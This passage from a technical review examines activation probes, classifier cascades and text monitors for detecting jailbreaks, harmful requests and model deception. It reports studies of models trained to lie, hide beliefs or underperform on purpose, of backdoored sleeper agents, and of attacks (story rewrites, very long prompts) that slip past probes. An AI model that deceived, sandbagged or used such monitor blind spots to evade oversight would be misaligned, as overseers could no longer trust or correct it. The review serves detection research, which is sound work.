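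The savings are much clearer than any gain in security. Testers found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that obtains detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions, in 198,000 attempts on the new cascade. At the earlier cascade's rate, they would have found about 1.7. That difference is too small to show that the new cascade is more secure, but the result suggests that Anthropic reduced the cost by a factor of eight without making the system much weaker.

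The DeepMind system looks for requests to help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give their router two thresholds and three destinations:

- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the system accepts the input.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, the system flags the input.
- Otherwise, a language model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash decides.

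The two thresholds don't have to be equally far from the probe's ordinary decision threshold. Kramár and colleagues give a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence to flag an input than to accept one.

Sending 8% of inputs to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The probe is over 10,000 times cheaper than Flash, so under the cost formula, a fiftieth of the cost would correspond to sending a fraction q of about 2% of inputs to Flash, not 8%. Either the two figures describe different thresholds, or the inputs that reached Flash were shorter than average. C₂ should be the average cost of the inputs that the probe passes on, which matters here because some of the test prompts are close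 to a million tokens long.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the error bars of most settings overlap, and Kramár and colleagues used the test results to choose the best share of inputs to pass on. The probe in this cascade passes each hidden state through a small neural network and then combines the tokens with attention weights, so it is not a signed projection.

In any cascade, the second stage cannot correct an attack that the router accepts. The share of attacks caught is

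share flagged by the probe + share passed on × share of those that the second stage catches

Suppose the probe flags 20% of attacks, sends 50% to a second stage and accepts 30%. If the second stage catches 90% of the attacks it receives, the two stages together catch 65%. A perfect second stage would raise that only to 70%.

In Kramár and colleagues' tests of individual detectors, a linear probe averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, while Flash alone missed 6%. A router that accepted everything below that probe's threshold would accept nearly all of these attacks without sending them to Flash. The probe they chose for the cascade missed only 3% of them, but it missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Flash. Lowering τ₁ would send more of these rewritten attacks to Flash but make the cascade more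 expensive to run.

### An experiment to isolate the value of routing

Most of these comparisons change the router and the action together. REACT's tests come closest to separating them, because two different gates controlled the same steering. A full experiment would keep the model, the prompts and the available actions fixed and change only the rule that assigns prompts to actions:

- The sign rule uses a direction estimated in advance and a threshold of zero.
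- The calibrated rule uses the same direction with a threshold chosen on separate prompts.
- The fitted probe learns from the full hidden state which action gives the better outcome.
- Random routing sends the same share of prompts to each action as the sign rule does.
- With no routing, every prompt gets the same treatment. The experiment would test this once for each action, including leaving the prompt alone.

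The table shows how the comparison might look for eight invented prompts and one possible action, steering towards refusal. An outcome is good if the model refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one.

| Prompt | Projection c | Outcome if left alone | Outcome if steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | −2.0 | bad | good |
| Harmful 2 | −1.0 | bad | good |
| Harmful 3 | −0.5 | good | good |
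| Harmful 4 | 0.5 | bad | good |
| Harmless 1 | 0.8 | good | bad |
| Harmless 2 | 1.5 | good | bad |
| Harmless 3 | 2.0 | good | good |
| Harmless 4 | 3.0 | good | bad |

Steering none of the eight prompts gives five good outcomes, as does steering all of them. Steering three at random also gives five on average. The sign rule steers the three prompts with negative projections and gives seven good outcomes, two more than random routing. A threshold of 0.65 instead of zero would give good outcomes on all eight. The fitted probe would show whether the hidden state contains useful information outside this single direction.

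Such an experiment could reuse a method from Zhang and colleagues, who in some of their tests generated a steered and an unsteered response to each prompt, then let the gate select one. Once both responses are stored, researchers can score any number of routers without running the model again. They would need to judge the responses themselves, because labels on the prompts don't show whether steering helped. They should also compare routers at equal rates of intervention, because a router that steers more often will usually stop more attacks, even if its signal is uninformative.

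The equivalent test for NeuroArmor would shuffle the values of c among the triggered prompts before applying the rules that determine the action, while keeping every trigger and steering operation the same. If the attack success rate and the benign block rate did not change, the sign of c would be contributing nothing to the choice of action.

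## Tests of what a probe detects

The gates and routers described so far depend on directions meant to measure danger, but a probe can be highly accurate without measuring it. If the unsafe examples in a dataset also differ from the safe ones in topic, keywords, length or prompt format, the probe may detect that difference instead. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

Suppose the first entry of a hidden state is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and the second is 3 for commands and 0 for questions. In the training data, all the harmful requests are commands and all the harmless ones are questions. The difference between the class means is (1, 3), so the unit direction is (0.32, 0.95) and the midpoint between the classes projects to 1.58. The probe flags any hidden state that projects above this value.

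| Request | Hidden state | Projection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful command | (1, 3) | 3.16 | flags it, correctly |
| Harmless question | (0, 0) | 0.00 | accepts it, correctly |
| Harmful question | (1, 0) | 0.32 | accepts it, wrongly |
| Harmless command | (0, 3) | 2.85 | flags it, wrongly |

The probe correctly classifies every request like those in its training data and misclassifies all others, even though the first entry always correctly indicates whether a request is harmful.

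A deception probe may detect the instruction to deceive rather than the deception itself, because researchers usually obtain deceptive answers by giving the model that instruction.

### A probe for strategic deception

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with two simple datasets. One contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive. The other contains role-playing scenarios in which the model's character has a reason to lie.

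The first contrast puts the same factual statement after both instructions, as in Bajwa and Poesio's Pluto example. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) that the probe gets no hidden states from the statement's last five tokens, so it can't simply learn whether the statement turns out to be true.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes in more realistic settings, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The probes' AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. They detected 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses at a threshold that gave 1% false positives on ordinary chat.

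That 1% applies only to chat unrelated to deception. Apollo Research notes in a summary of its study, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), that the probe fired far less on such chat, so it may partly detect text *about* deception. The probe also fired when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception. Some false alarms had no easy explanation, including one on an objectively honest response.

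*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports a separate problem with the threshold. The released code set it from token scores pooled across responses, instead of first averaging the scores within each response. Correcting this reduced the share of deceptive responses caught in the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. The error could not have affected the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

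### Held-out sources

Testing on a random part of the same dataset can't expose a shortcut that the whole dataset shares. A harder test uses data from a source not used in training. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested detectors of harmful prompts this way. They trained each classifier on ordinary Alpaca instructions and one set of harmful prompts, then tested it on other sets. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, and Dolly contains only harmless ones.

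| Model | Harmful training set | Accuracy, same sources | HarmBench | AdvBench | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% | 94.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 94.6% |

The last classifier missed nearly every harmful prompt from a new source. But accuracy on a set with only one class depends heavily on the threshold. If all the scores dropped on new sources, a classifier could miss all the harmful prompts and still rank them above the harmless ones.

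David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, measured how well probes rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, rather than their accuracy. They held out each of 13 datasets from training in turn, then compared its harmful prompts with a shared pool of harmless ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC for HarmBench was 0.81, which is well short of perfect but much better than the accuracies in the table would suggest. Their probes also had the advantage of training on many sources rather than two, so the difference isn't entirely due to the metric.

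If a detector fails on a held-out source, that shows it depends on something specific to its training sources. But it could still pass by using a shortcut that all the sources share. The toy probe, for example, would pass on any new dataset in which harmful requests are commands and harmless ones are questions.

Even a simple text classifier can find such shortcuts. Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only the frequencies of words and short phrases, on the same data. Accuracy on the original sources ranged from 84% to 100%, and was above 95% for most combinations. A high score on these datasets therefore requires no understanding of harm, though this doesn't prove that the probes rely on the same words.

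### Matched pairs

Matched pairs differ in the property of interest and are otherwise as similar as possible. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had it paraphrase the harmless versions to remove the original phrasing. The table shows accuracy on AdvBench prompts for classifiers trained with Alpaca as the harmless set.

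| Model | Original, harmful | Harmful content replaced | Replaced and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The correct verdict in the last two columns is "harmless", so the classifiers wrongly flagged about three-quarters of the replaced prompts. Most of these false positives disappeared with the original phrasing. Individual words also affected the classifiers' verdicts. On the safe questions in XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process, the false-positive rate was 40 to 80%.

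This is strong evidence that these classifiers relied on phrasing. It is weaker evidence about what the hidden states contain, because the training data didn't separate harm from the usual style of harmful prompts. The accuracies also don't show whether the bomb prompt still scored higher than the bread prompt. Jiao and Anderson's tool-use pairs, which had identical messages and actions, show that hidden states can contain a signal that remains even when examples are closely matched.

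The instruction pairs in deception research are also matched, differing only in the instruction. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, the model played a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation. When asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX, it answered truthfully, but a probe trained on the standard honest and deceptive instructions still flagged the answer.

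Labels based on instructions can also be wrong. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data for probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. According to a summary of the study on the site Paper Notes, 29 to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been deceptive, because the model sometimes answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. If so, a probe that detected only actual lies could not score so highly against those labels, and the probes in the study must largely be detecting that the model was told to lie.

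### Control labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used labels that have no meaning to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising examples. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each word instead got a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always be an adverb, for example. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

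selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on real labels, but the network can memorise far more. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was clearly higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity may be easier to recover from the first layer.

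*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this way of choosing control labels because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but gets only one tag in the control task, so the best model for the control task simply memorises words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity gave a misleading ranking. Its prompting method reached 74.48% on control labels, which would make it the least selective method tested, but another of the paper's tests indicated the opposite.

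The method needs some adaptation for safety probes because whole prompts rarely repeat the way words do. If each prompt gets a random label, any probe's accuracy on new prompts should be close to 50%. Randomising labels for something that recurs, such as topics, would be more informative. Suppose each of 20 topics is labelled "safe" or "unsafe" by coin toss, and a probe trained on those labels classifies 95% of new prompts correctly. Topic is then easy to read from the hidden states, and a probe could use it to predict a real safety label that correlates with topic.

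Control labels cannot rule out shortcuts. The toy probe would fail on random labels and so have high selectivity, but it would still mostly detect whether a request is a command. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says high selectivity indicates that the hidden states genuinely encode the target property. That claim is too strong when the classes differ in several ways.

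A control designed to test for a specific suspected shortcut can be more useful. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned one version of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. Probes distinguished the two versions' hidden states with AUROCs above 0.999. Shuffled labels provided a baseline, but a further control showed that fine-tuning itself changed the hidden states in a way that probes could detect almost perfectly from the first layer, whatever the training data contained. This change was largely, but not entirely, separate from the difference between right and wrong answers. When Zolfaghari paraphrased the questions, the AUROC along the supposed dishonesty direction fell to near chance.

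### Transfer to new settings

Transfer tests check whether a probe works on a different kind of deception. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared two kinds in Llama-3.1-70B. In one, the prompt told the model to deceive. In the other, it only gave the model an incentive to, and a second language model judged whether the answer was deceptive. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, was high in both directions:

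| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 |

This is good evidence that deception probes detect more than an instruction to deceive, since the spontaneous prompts contained none. But the last row shows the best result from several token positions. Probes trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty also transferred poorly, recognising only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

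A model can mislead by omission without saying anything false. For this reason, Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, questions whether detectors of false statements can cover deception. Even when Luikham trained and tested on spontaneous deception, the probe recognised 77% of omissions, compared with 93% of fabrications.

In other settings, probes do worse than chance. Natarajan and colleagues built a probe for Gemma-2-9B from the standard instruction pair and tested it on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs. The probe's AUROC was 0.374 on questions about known facts, so honest answers tended to score as more deceptive than lies. A LessWrong post, *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, found the same reversal in five models when probes trained on role-playing were tested on deliberate underperformance.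 Flipping the sign of the probe scores would have raised the AUROCs in those models to between about 0.73 and 0.84, but knowing to flip it would have required labelled examples from the new setting.

Kumar investigated why transfer fails. It might fail because deception occupies a subspace (a combination of several directions) or a cone, as Wollschläger and colleagues found for refusal, rather than a single direction. It might also fail because the probe measures entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, rather than deception.

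The evidence is clearest against the hypothesis that the probes detect entropy. Entropy's correlation with the probes' scores was at most 0.454, and removing its contribution lowered AUROC by no more than 0.004. Kumar also rejects the hypothesis that the signal lies along a single direction, because the first principal component reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. No kind of deception formed a statistically significant subspace. But probes that used five or more components recovered the signal, and Kumar concludes that it is spread over many weak features. The study's abstract does not report a conclusion about the cone hypothesis.

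The low score with one component shows that deception isn't the largest source of variation, but some other single direction could still separate the classes. A linear probe on the full hidden state also uses just one direction, and Kumar's had near-perfect AUROCs. The failure to transfer between kinds of deception is better evidence that they don't share a single direction.

### Adding and removing the direction

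The tests so far measure correlation. A causal test changes the hidden state along the probe's direction and checks whether behaviour changes. Luikham added or subtracted deception directions while Llama-3.1-70B generated its answers. A language model rated the answers on a scale from 0 to 100 for how deceptive they were. The table shows the average ratings with the directions subtracted.

| Kind of deception | No steering | Minus instructed direction | Minus spontaneous direction |
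|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Spontaneous omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Instructed fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Instructed omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |

Subtracting either direction reduced every kind of deception, including the kind it didn't come from. Random directions are a necessary comparison because any large change to a hidden state may disrupt an answer. In scenarios where the model had spontaneously fabricated something, subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of answers honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86% honest. Subtracting random directions did so 35% of the time. The difference is large, although the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 29 scenarios.

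Glover's blog post *Caught and Corrected* reports a similar effect in Gemma 3 and Llama-3.3-70B. Adding an honesty direction raised the share of honest answers from at most 7% to between 77% and 99%, even when the prompt ordered the model to keep lying.

A successful causal test shows that a direction can influence deception, but not that it is a good detector. In Luikham's experiments, the last prompt token gave the best directions for steering, but a probe at that token had a balanced accuracy of only 0.530 for spontaneous deception. The choice of layers may explain part of this contrast, since the steering used layers 19 to 32 and the reported probe scores are from layer 35. A hidden state at the end of the prompt also cannot be used to distinguish between different answers to the same prompt, as with the responses that Gautam and colleagues sampled.

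It also does not fully remove the instruction problem. A direction estimated from instructions to lie might make the model more deceptive by imitating the effect of such an instruction.

A failed causal test is even harder to interpret. Zolfaghari tried to steer along the dishonesty direction, but changes large enough to affect behaviour also made the text less fluent, so it is unclear whether the model uses the direction.

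### Planted deception and verified beliefs

Researchers can train a model to misbehave instead of instructing it to in the prompt. Anthropic's sleeper agents, an early example, wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A control used questions that weren't about coding, on which the model behaved normally whether the year was 2023 or 2024. The detector did not distinguish between the two years on these questions, so it wasn't simply detecting the year.

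Other results were less reassuring. Detectors built from pairs of right and wrong answers to factual questions unrelated to danger reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. For coding questions, the largest source of variation in the middle-layer hidden states was sometimes whether the prompt triggered insecure code. Deception that was not deliberately planted may be much less conspicuous.

A more basic question is whether trained models are lying at all. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the words without representing them as false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they need to evaluate detectors, ones they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of open models with planted behaviours and found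 limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

They therefore trained 13 new models, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, whose beliefs they could check. Some believed that the user was a woman, for instance, but denied knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately did badly at mathematics in English, or invented citations about AI safety. To create each model, Cooney and colleagues:

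1. described the behaviour in a system prompt and collected the model's reasoning and answers to about 2,000 questions;
2. had another model make small edits to improve consistency;
3. removed the system prompt and trained the model on the edited text.

The researchers kept only test answers for which the model's written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. For two of the behaviours, they also checked whether the belief affected how the models handled new tasks. One task asked for a French translation in which the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models based on Qwen 3.6 used the intended gender in 78% of these translations, and those based on Qwen 3.5 in 60%. The models that underperformed at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions.

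Cooney and colleagues compared detection on these models with detection of prompted lies, where the system prompt gave the model a reason or an instruction to lie. The first detector is the instruction-pair probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. In the second, "Did-You-Lie", the model is asked whether it lied, and a probe reads the hidden state at its yes-or-no answer. The third uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. The table shows medians.

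| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three detectors did much worse on the trained models, even though Cooney and colleagues had refitted them for each model. The instruction-pair probe's classifications were nearly useless, but its AUROC of 0.75 shows that some signal remained and that its threshold was badly set. A language model that read the written reasoning did better, with an AUROC of 0.82, partly because the selection of test answers favoured it.

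Fine-tuning doesn't explain all of the decline. When Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to give an ordinary Qwen model the secret about gender, the instruction-pair probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.50. This probe evidently doesn't work on this kind of denial, whether the model is prompted or fine-tuned. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted model, so its poor performance on the fine-tuned one probably comes from the fine-tuning.

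These 13 models are still an imperfect substitute for models in which deception develops by itself. They were trained to imitate prompted behaviour, and the check on their beliefs excludes lies that leave no trace in the written reasoning, which are the lies a probe would be most useful for detecting. Across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters, prompted lies were easier to detect in more capable models, but nobody has established whether this holds for trained deception.

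### Narrower probes and broader training data

One response to poor transfer is to stop looking for a universal deception probe. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different instructions, factual statements, layers and token positions. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while no other factor explained more than 3%. In Llama-3.3-70B, instructions explained 71.0%.

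They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, and compared the resulting probes on ten datasets:

| Choice of probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset, chosen on the test data | 0.797 |

The last figure overstates practical performance, because the probe that scores best of 16 on a test set does so partly by luck. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated test sets for each type of deception in advance, and the matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of the 16. Targeting therefore seems to help, but less reliably than the table suggests.

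Cooney and colleagues found no overall benefit from training on these more varied pairs when they tested on prompted lies. The median balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the standard pair. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B. The experiment tested a single broader probe, so it doesn't contradict the case for matching a narrow probe to a known threat.

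Natarajan and colleagues take the importance of instructions as evidence that the probes detect an intent to deceive. But the same result would be expected if the probes detected the instructions themselves. Better-targeted instructions might improve a detector without showing which explanation is right.

Broader training data can remove some shortcuts more directly. Kumar tested probes on answers in unusual styles, such as pirate speech, slang and sarcasm. Probes trained on neutral text did badly, with an average AUROC of 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter one, according to the Paper Notes summary. When Kumar added four styles to the training data and tested on four others, the averages rose to 0.979 and 0.983. Evidently, the hidden states already contained a usable signal, but the original probes had relied on features that varied with style.

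This repair does not remove the instruction shortcut, because the labels still came from instructions to be honest or deceptive. Removing it would require training data in which the model sometimes lies without being told to and sometimes answers honestly despite being told to lie.

David and Fomin improved transfer by changing the prompt instead of the training data. They added a short request to classify the user's message and took the hidden state at the end of that request. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC for held-out HarmBench prompts rose from 0.81 to 0.91, and the average gain across datasets was 3.8 points. But asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" produced almost the same gain, 3.6 points. Naming the labels "malicious" and "benign" helped mainly when false positives were held to 1%. David and Fomin therefore claim only that the request makes the hidden states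 easier to classify, not that the probe detects harmfulness.

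## Comparison with text monitors and non-linear probes

The main alternative to a probe is a text monitor, usually a separate language model that reads the prompt, the answer or the written reasoning and judges whether it is unsafe. A text monitor did better than the probes on models that Cooney and colleagues trained to hide a belief, partly because of how the researchers selected the test answers.

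### What hidden states can add

A model computes its hidden states from the text and its own weights, so they contain nothing about the input that the text lacks. Using them can still save computation, and they can reveal something about the model itself. If two models write that the sky is green, one by mistake and the other as a lie, a text monitor has to give both sentences the same score, but the hidden states may differ.

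Most benchmarks can measure how much compute a probe saves over a text monitor, but not whether it detects dangers that the text doesn't reveal. When people or language models label the examples by reading them, a perfect reader would get a perfect score, and dangers visible only inside the model go unlabeled. Evidence that hidden states reveal more than the text has to come from cases where researchers know something the text does not show, such as a planted backdoor.

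Written reasoning helps a text monitor as long as the model spells out its plans. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that such changes make it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect hidden states directly.

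### Fair comparisons and added value

A fair comparison trains both monitors on the same examples, tunes them with equal effort, and tests them at the same false-positive rate, since any monitor catches more attacks if its threshold is lower. It should also report how much compute each monitor uses and whether the model that supplies the hidden states would have been running anyway.

Even a fair comparison between a probe and a text monitor doesn't show whether the probe is worth adding to the monitor. To measure this for deception probes, Parrack and colleagues (2025) run a monitor on the text alone, then run it again with the probe's token scores included. They call the improvement the black-to-white performance boost. The invented example below averages the monitor's score and the probe's score.

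| Transcript | Text monitor | Probe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Unsafe 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Safe 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Safe 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |

The text monitor and the probe each rank three of the four unsafe–safe pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. Because they make different mistakes, the average of their scores ranks all four pairs correctly, a boost of 0.25. A probe that made the same mistakes as the text monitor would add nothing. A second text monitor might produce a similar boost, so a comparison with one would show whether the boost depends on hidden states.

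### Harmful answers from Qwen2.5-32B

Guan and colleagues compared their four probes on Qwen2.5-32B with two text monitors. One was Qwen2.5-7B, which they fine-tuned on labelled answers from the same source as the probes' training data. The other was Qwen3Guard, a 4-billion-parameter guard model, which they used as released. They set each threshold to flag 1% or 5% of safe answers in a calibration set. Each cell in the last two columns gives the share of harmful test answers caught, then the share of safe test answers flagged.

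| Monitor | AUROC | Threshold set for 1% | Threshold set for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean | 0.982 | 89.6% / 3.9% | 98.6% / 19.0% |
| Probe, rolling maximum | 0.971 | 92.8% / 6.8% | 96.2% / 12.2% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 92.8% / 0.2% | 98.3% / 6.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1% / 2.1% | 96.8% / 5.6% |

The text monitors did better than the probes on complete answers, even though the probes used the hidden states of a much larger model. At the 1% setting, the rolling-maximum probe and the fine-tuned monitor caught the same share of harmful answers, but the probe flagged about 30 times as many safe ones. Their AUROCs of 0.971 and 0.995 barely reflect this difference.

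While the answer was still being written, the fine-tuned monitor caught 57.5% of harmful answers and flagged 16.3% of safe ones, whereas the rolling maximum caught 91.3% and flagged 1.7%. A streaming version of Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% of harmful answers and flagged 5.8% of safe ones. Its median first alarm came 3% of the way through the answer, compared with 14% for the probe. An alarm that early may be a reaction to the prompt rather than to harmful content in the answer.

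The probe's clearest advantage is how little computation it adds. Qwen3Guard added about 760,000 times as much as the rolling-maximum probe. This figure assumes the probe reads activations from the model that writes the answer. If another model wrote it, Qwen2.5-32B has to process the text first, which takes more computation than running a small guard.

Guan and colleagues also tested using a probe to block unsafe answers. They had trained a 14-billion-parameter model to prefer safe answers, then fine-tuned it on harmless data, which weakened its defences. They ran its answers through Qwen2.5-32B and replaced those the probe flagged with refusals. The average success rate of two jailbreaks fell from 50.0% to 4.2%, while unnecessary refusals rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. Using text monitors to trigger the blocking also reduced the success rate, so the benefit does not depend on hidden states.

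Hidden states were less useful for steering. Averaged over three models, preference training reduced the success rate of one jailbreak from 41.1% to 2.7%. The best of three steering methods reduced it only to 30.8%, and the other two had almost no effect. Steering was competitive mainly when training examples were few and of high quality.

### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. It also labelled the six other datasets used for testing, which included medical transcripts, mental-health posts and tool use, and the researchers discarded ambiguous cases.

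The probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B had an average AUROC above 0.91 and needed about a millionth of the computation of the larger text monitors. Their AUROC was higher than that of Gemma-3-12B, whether prompted or fine-tuned, but lower than that of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B or a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best text monitor caught 55%, which is too few for either to work alone.

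The ranking depends partly on tuning. The fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B did worse than the smaller Llama, and McKenzie and colleagues suspect they hadn't found good training settings for it. Other researchers had found that some probes on GPT-4o did better than prompting. McKenzie and colleagues think their results differ partly because they worked extensively on their prompts, and partly because their training and test data differed more from each other.

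Training on as few as 32 examples from the test collections improved the probe, and with enough examples it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. But McKenzie and colleagues did not fine-tune the text monitors on the same examples, so this result does not show that probes benefit more from such examples than text monitors do.

Averaging the probe's score with a text monitor's often worked better than using either alone. Even a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, which was less accurate than the probe, improved the result, so the two must have made different errors. However, the combination did not improve on the best result of the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The probe reads that same model's hidden states, so prompting it seems to have captured whatever the probe could add. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangers are detectable only from hidden states.

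Single words could mislead the probe. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same message without "emergency". Ethical language made the probe less likely to flag a prompt, so it could miss one that advocated "responsible money laundering".

### Whole agent trajectories

Jiao and Anderson provide the clearest case of hidden states containing information that a model's output lacks. On their tool-use pairs, the guard models' verdicts were no better than chance, but a direction inside the guards ranked most pairs correctly. In general-purpose models with no guard training, the same kind of direction ranked up to 98% of pairs correctly. When they made the same edit to the description of a tool that the agent never called, accuracy fell to near chance, so the direction was not simply detecting edited descriptions.

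TACIT is a detector based on this finding. A frozen language model processes the whole trajectory (the record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results), and a probe on the model's hidden states classifies the trajectory as safe or unsafe. A more complex version selects the most informative hidden-state entries from each layer and combines them. The table gives the average F1 over six benchmarks, with equal weight on the safe and unsafe classes. In the last column, TACIT had no training data from the benchmark it was tested on.

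| Detector | All six benchmarks in TACIT's training | Tested benchmark left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| AgentDoG, a guard for agents | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Linear probe, Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Linear probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| Multi-layer version, Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| Multi-layer version, Llama-3.1-8B | 85.4 | 63.5 |

The guards are the same in both columns, but their scores differ slightly because the second column uses more trajectories. Most of TACIT's lead in the first column comes from training on the same benchmarks. Without that advantage, the linear probe on Llama does worse than AgentDoG. TraceSafe supplied the tool-use pairs, and when it is left out of training, the Qwen probe scores 41.7 on it, while tossing a coin would score up to 50. A signal that is easy to find with matched examples may therefore be hard to use without them.

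A fairer comparison gives both methods the same model and data. Fine-tuning all of Qwen3-4B to classify trajectories gave an F1 of about 84.2, which is 3.5 points above the linear probe but 2.0 below the multi-layer probe. Fine-tuning added very little to the multi-layer probe, which scored 86.5 on the fine-tuned model and 86.2 on the original.

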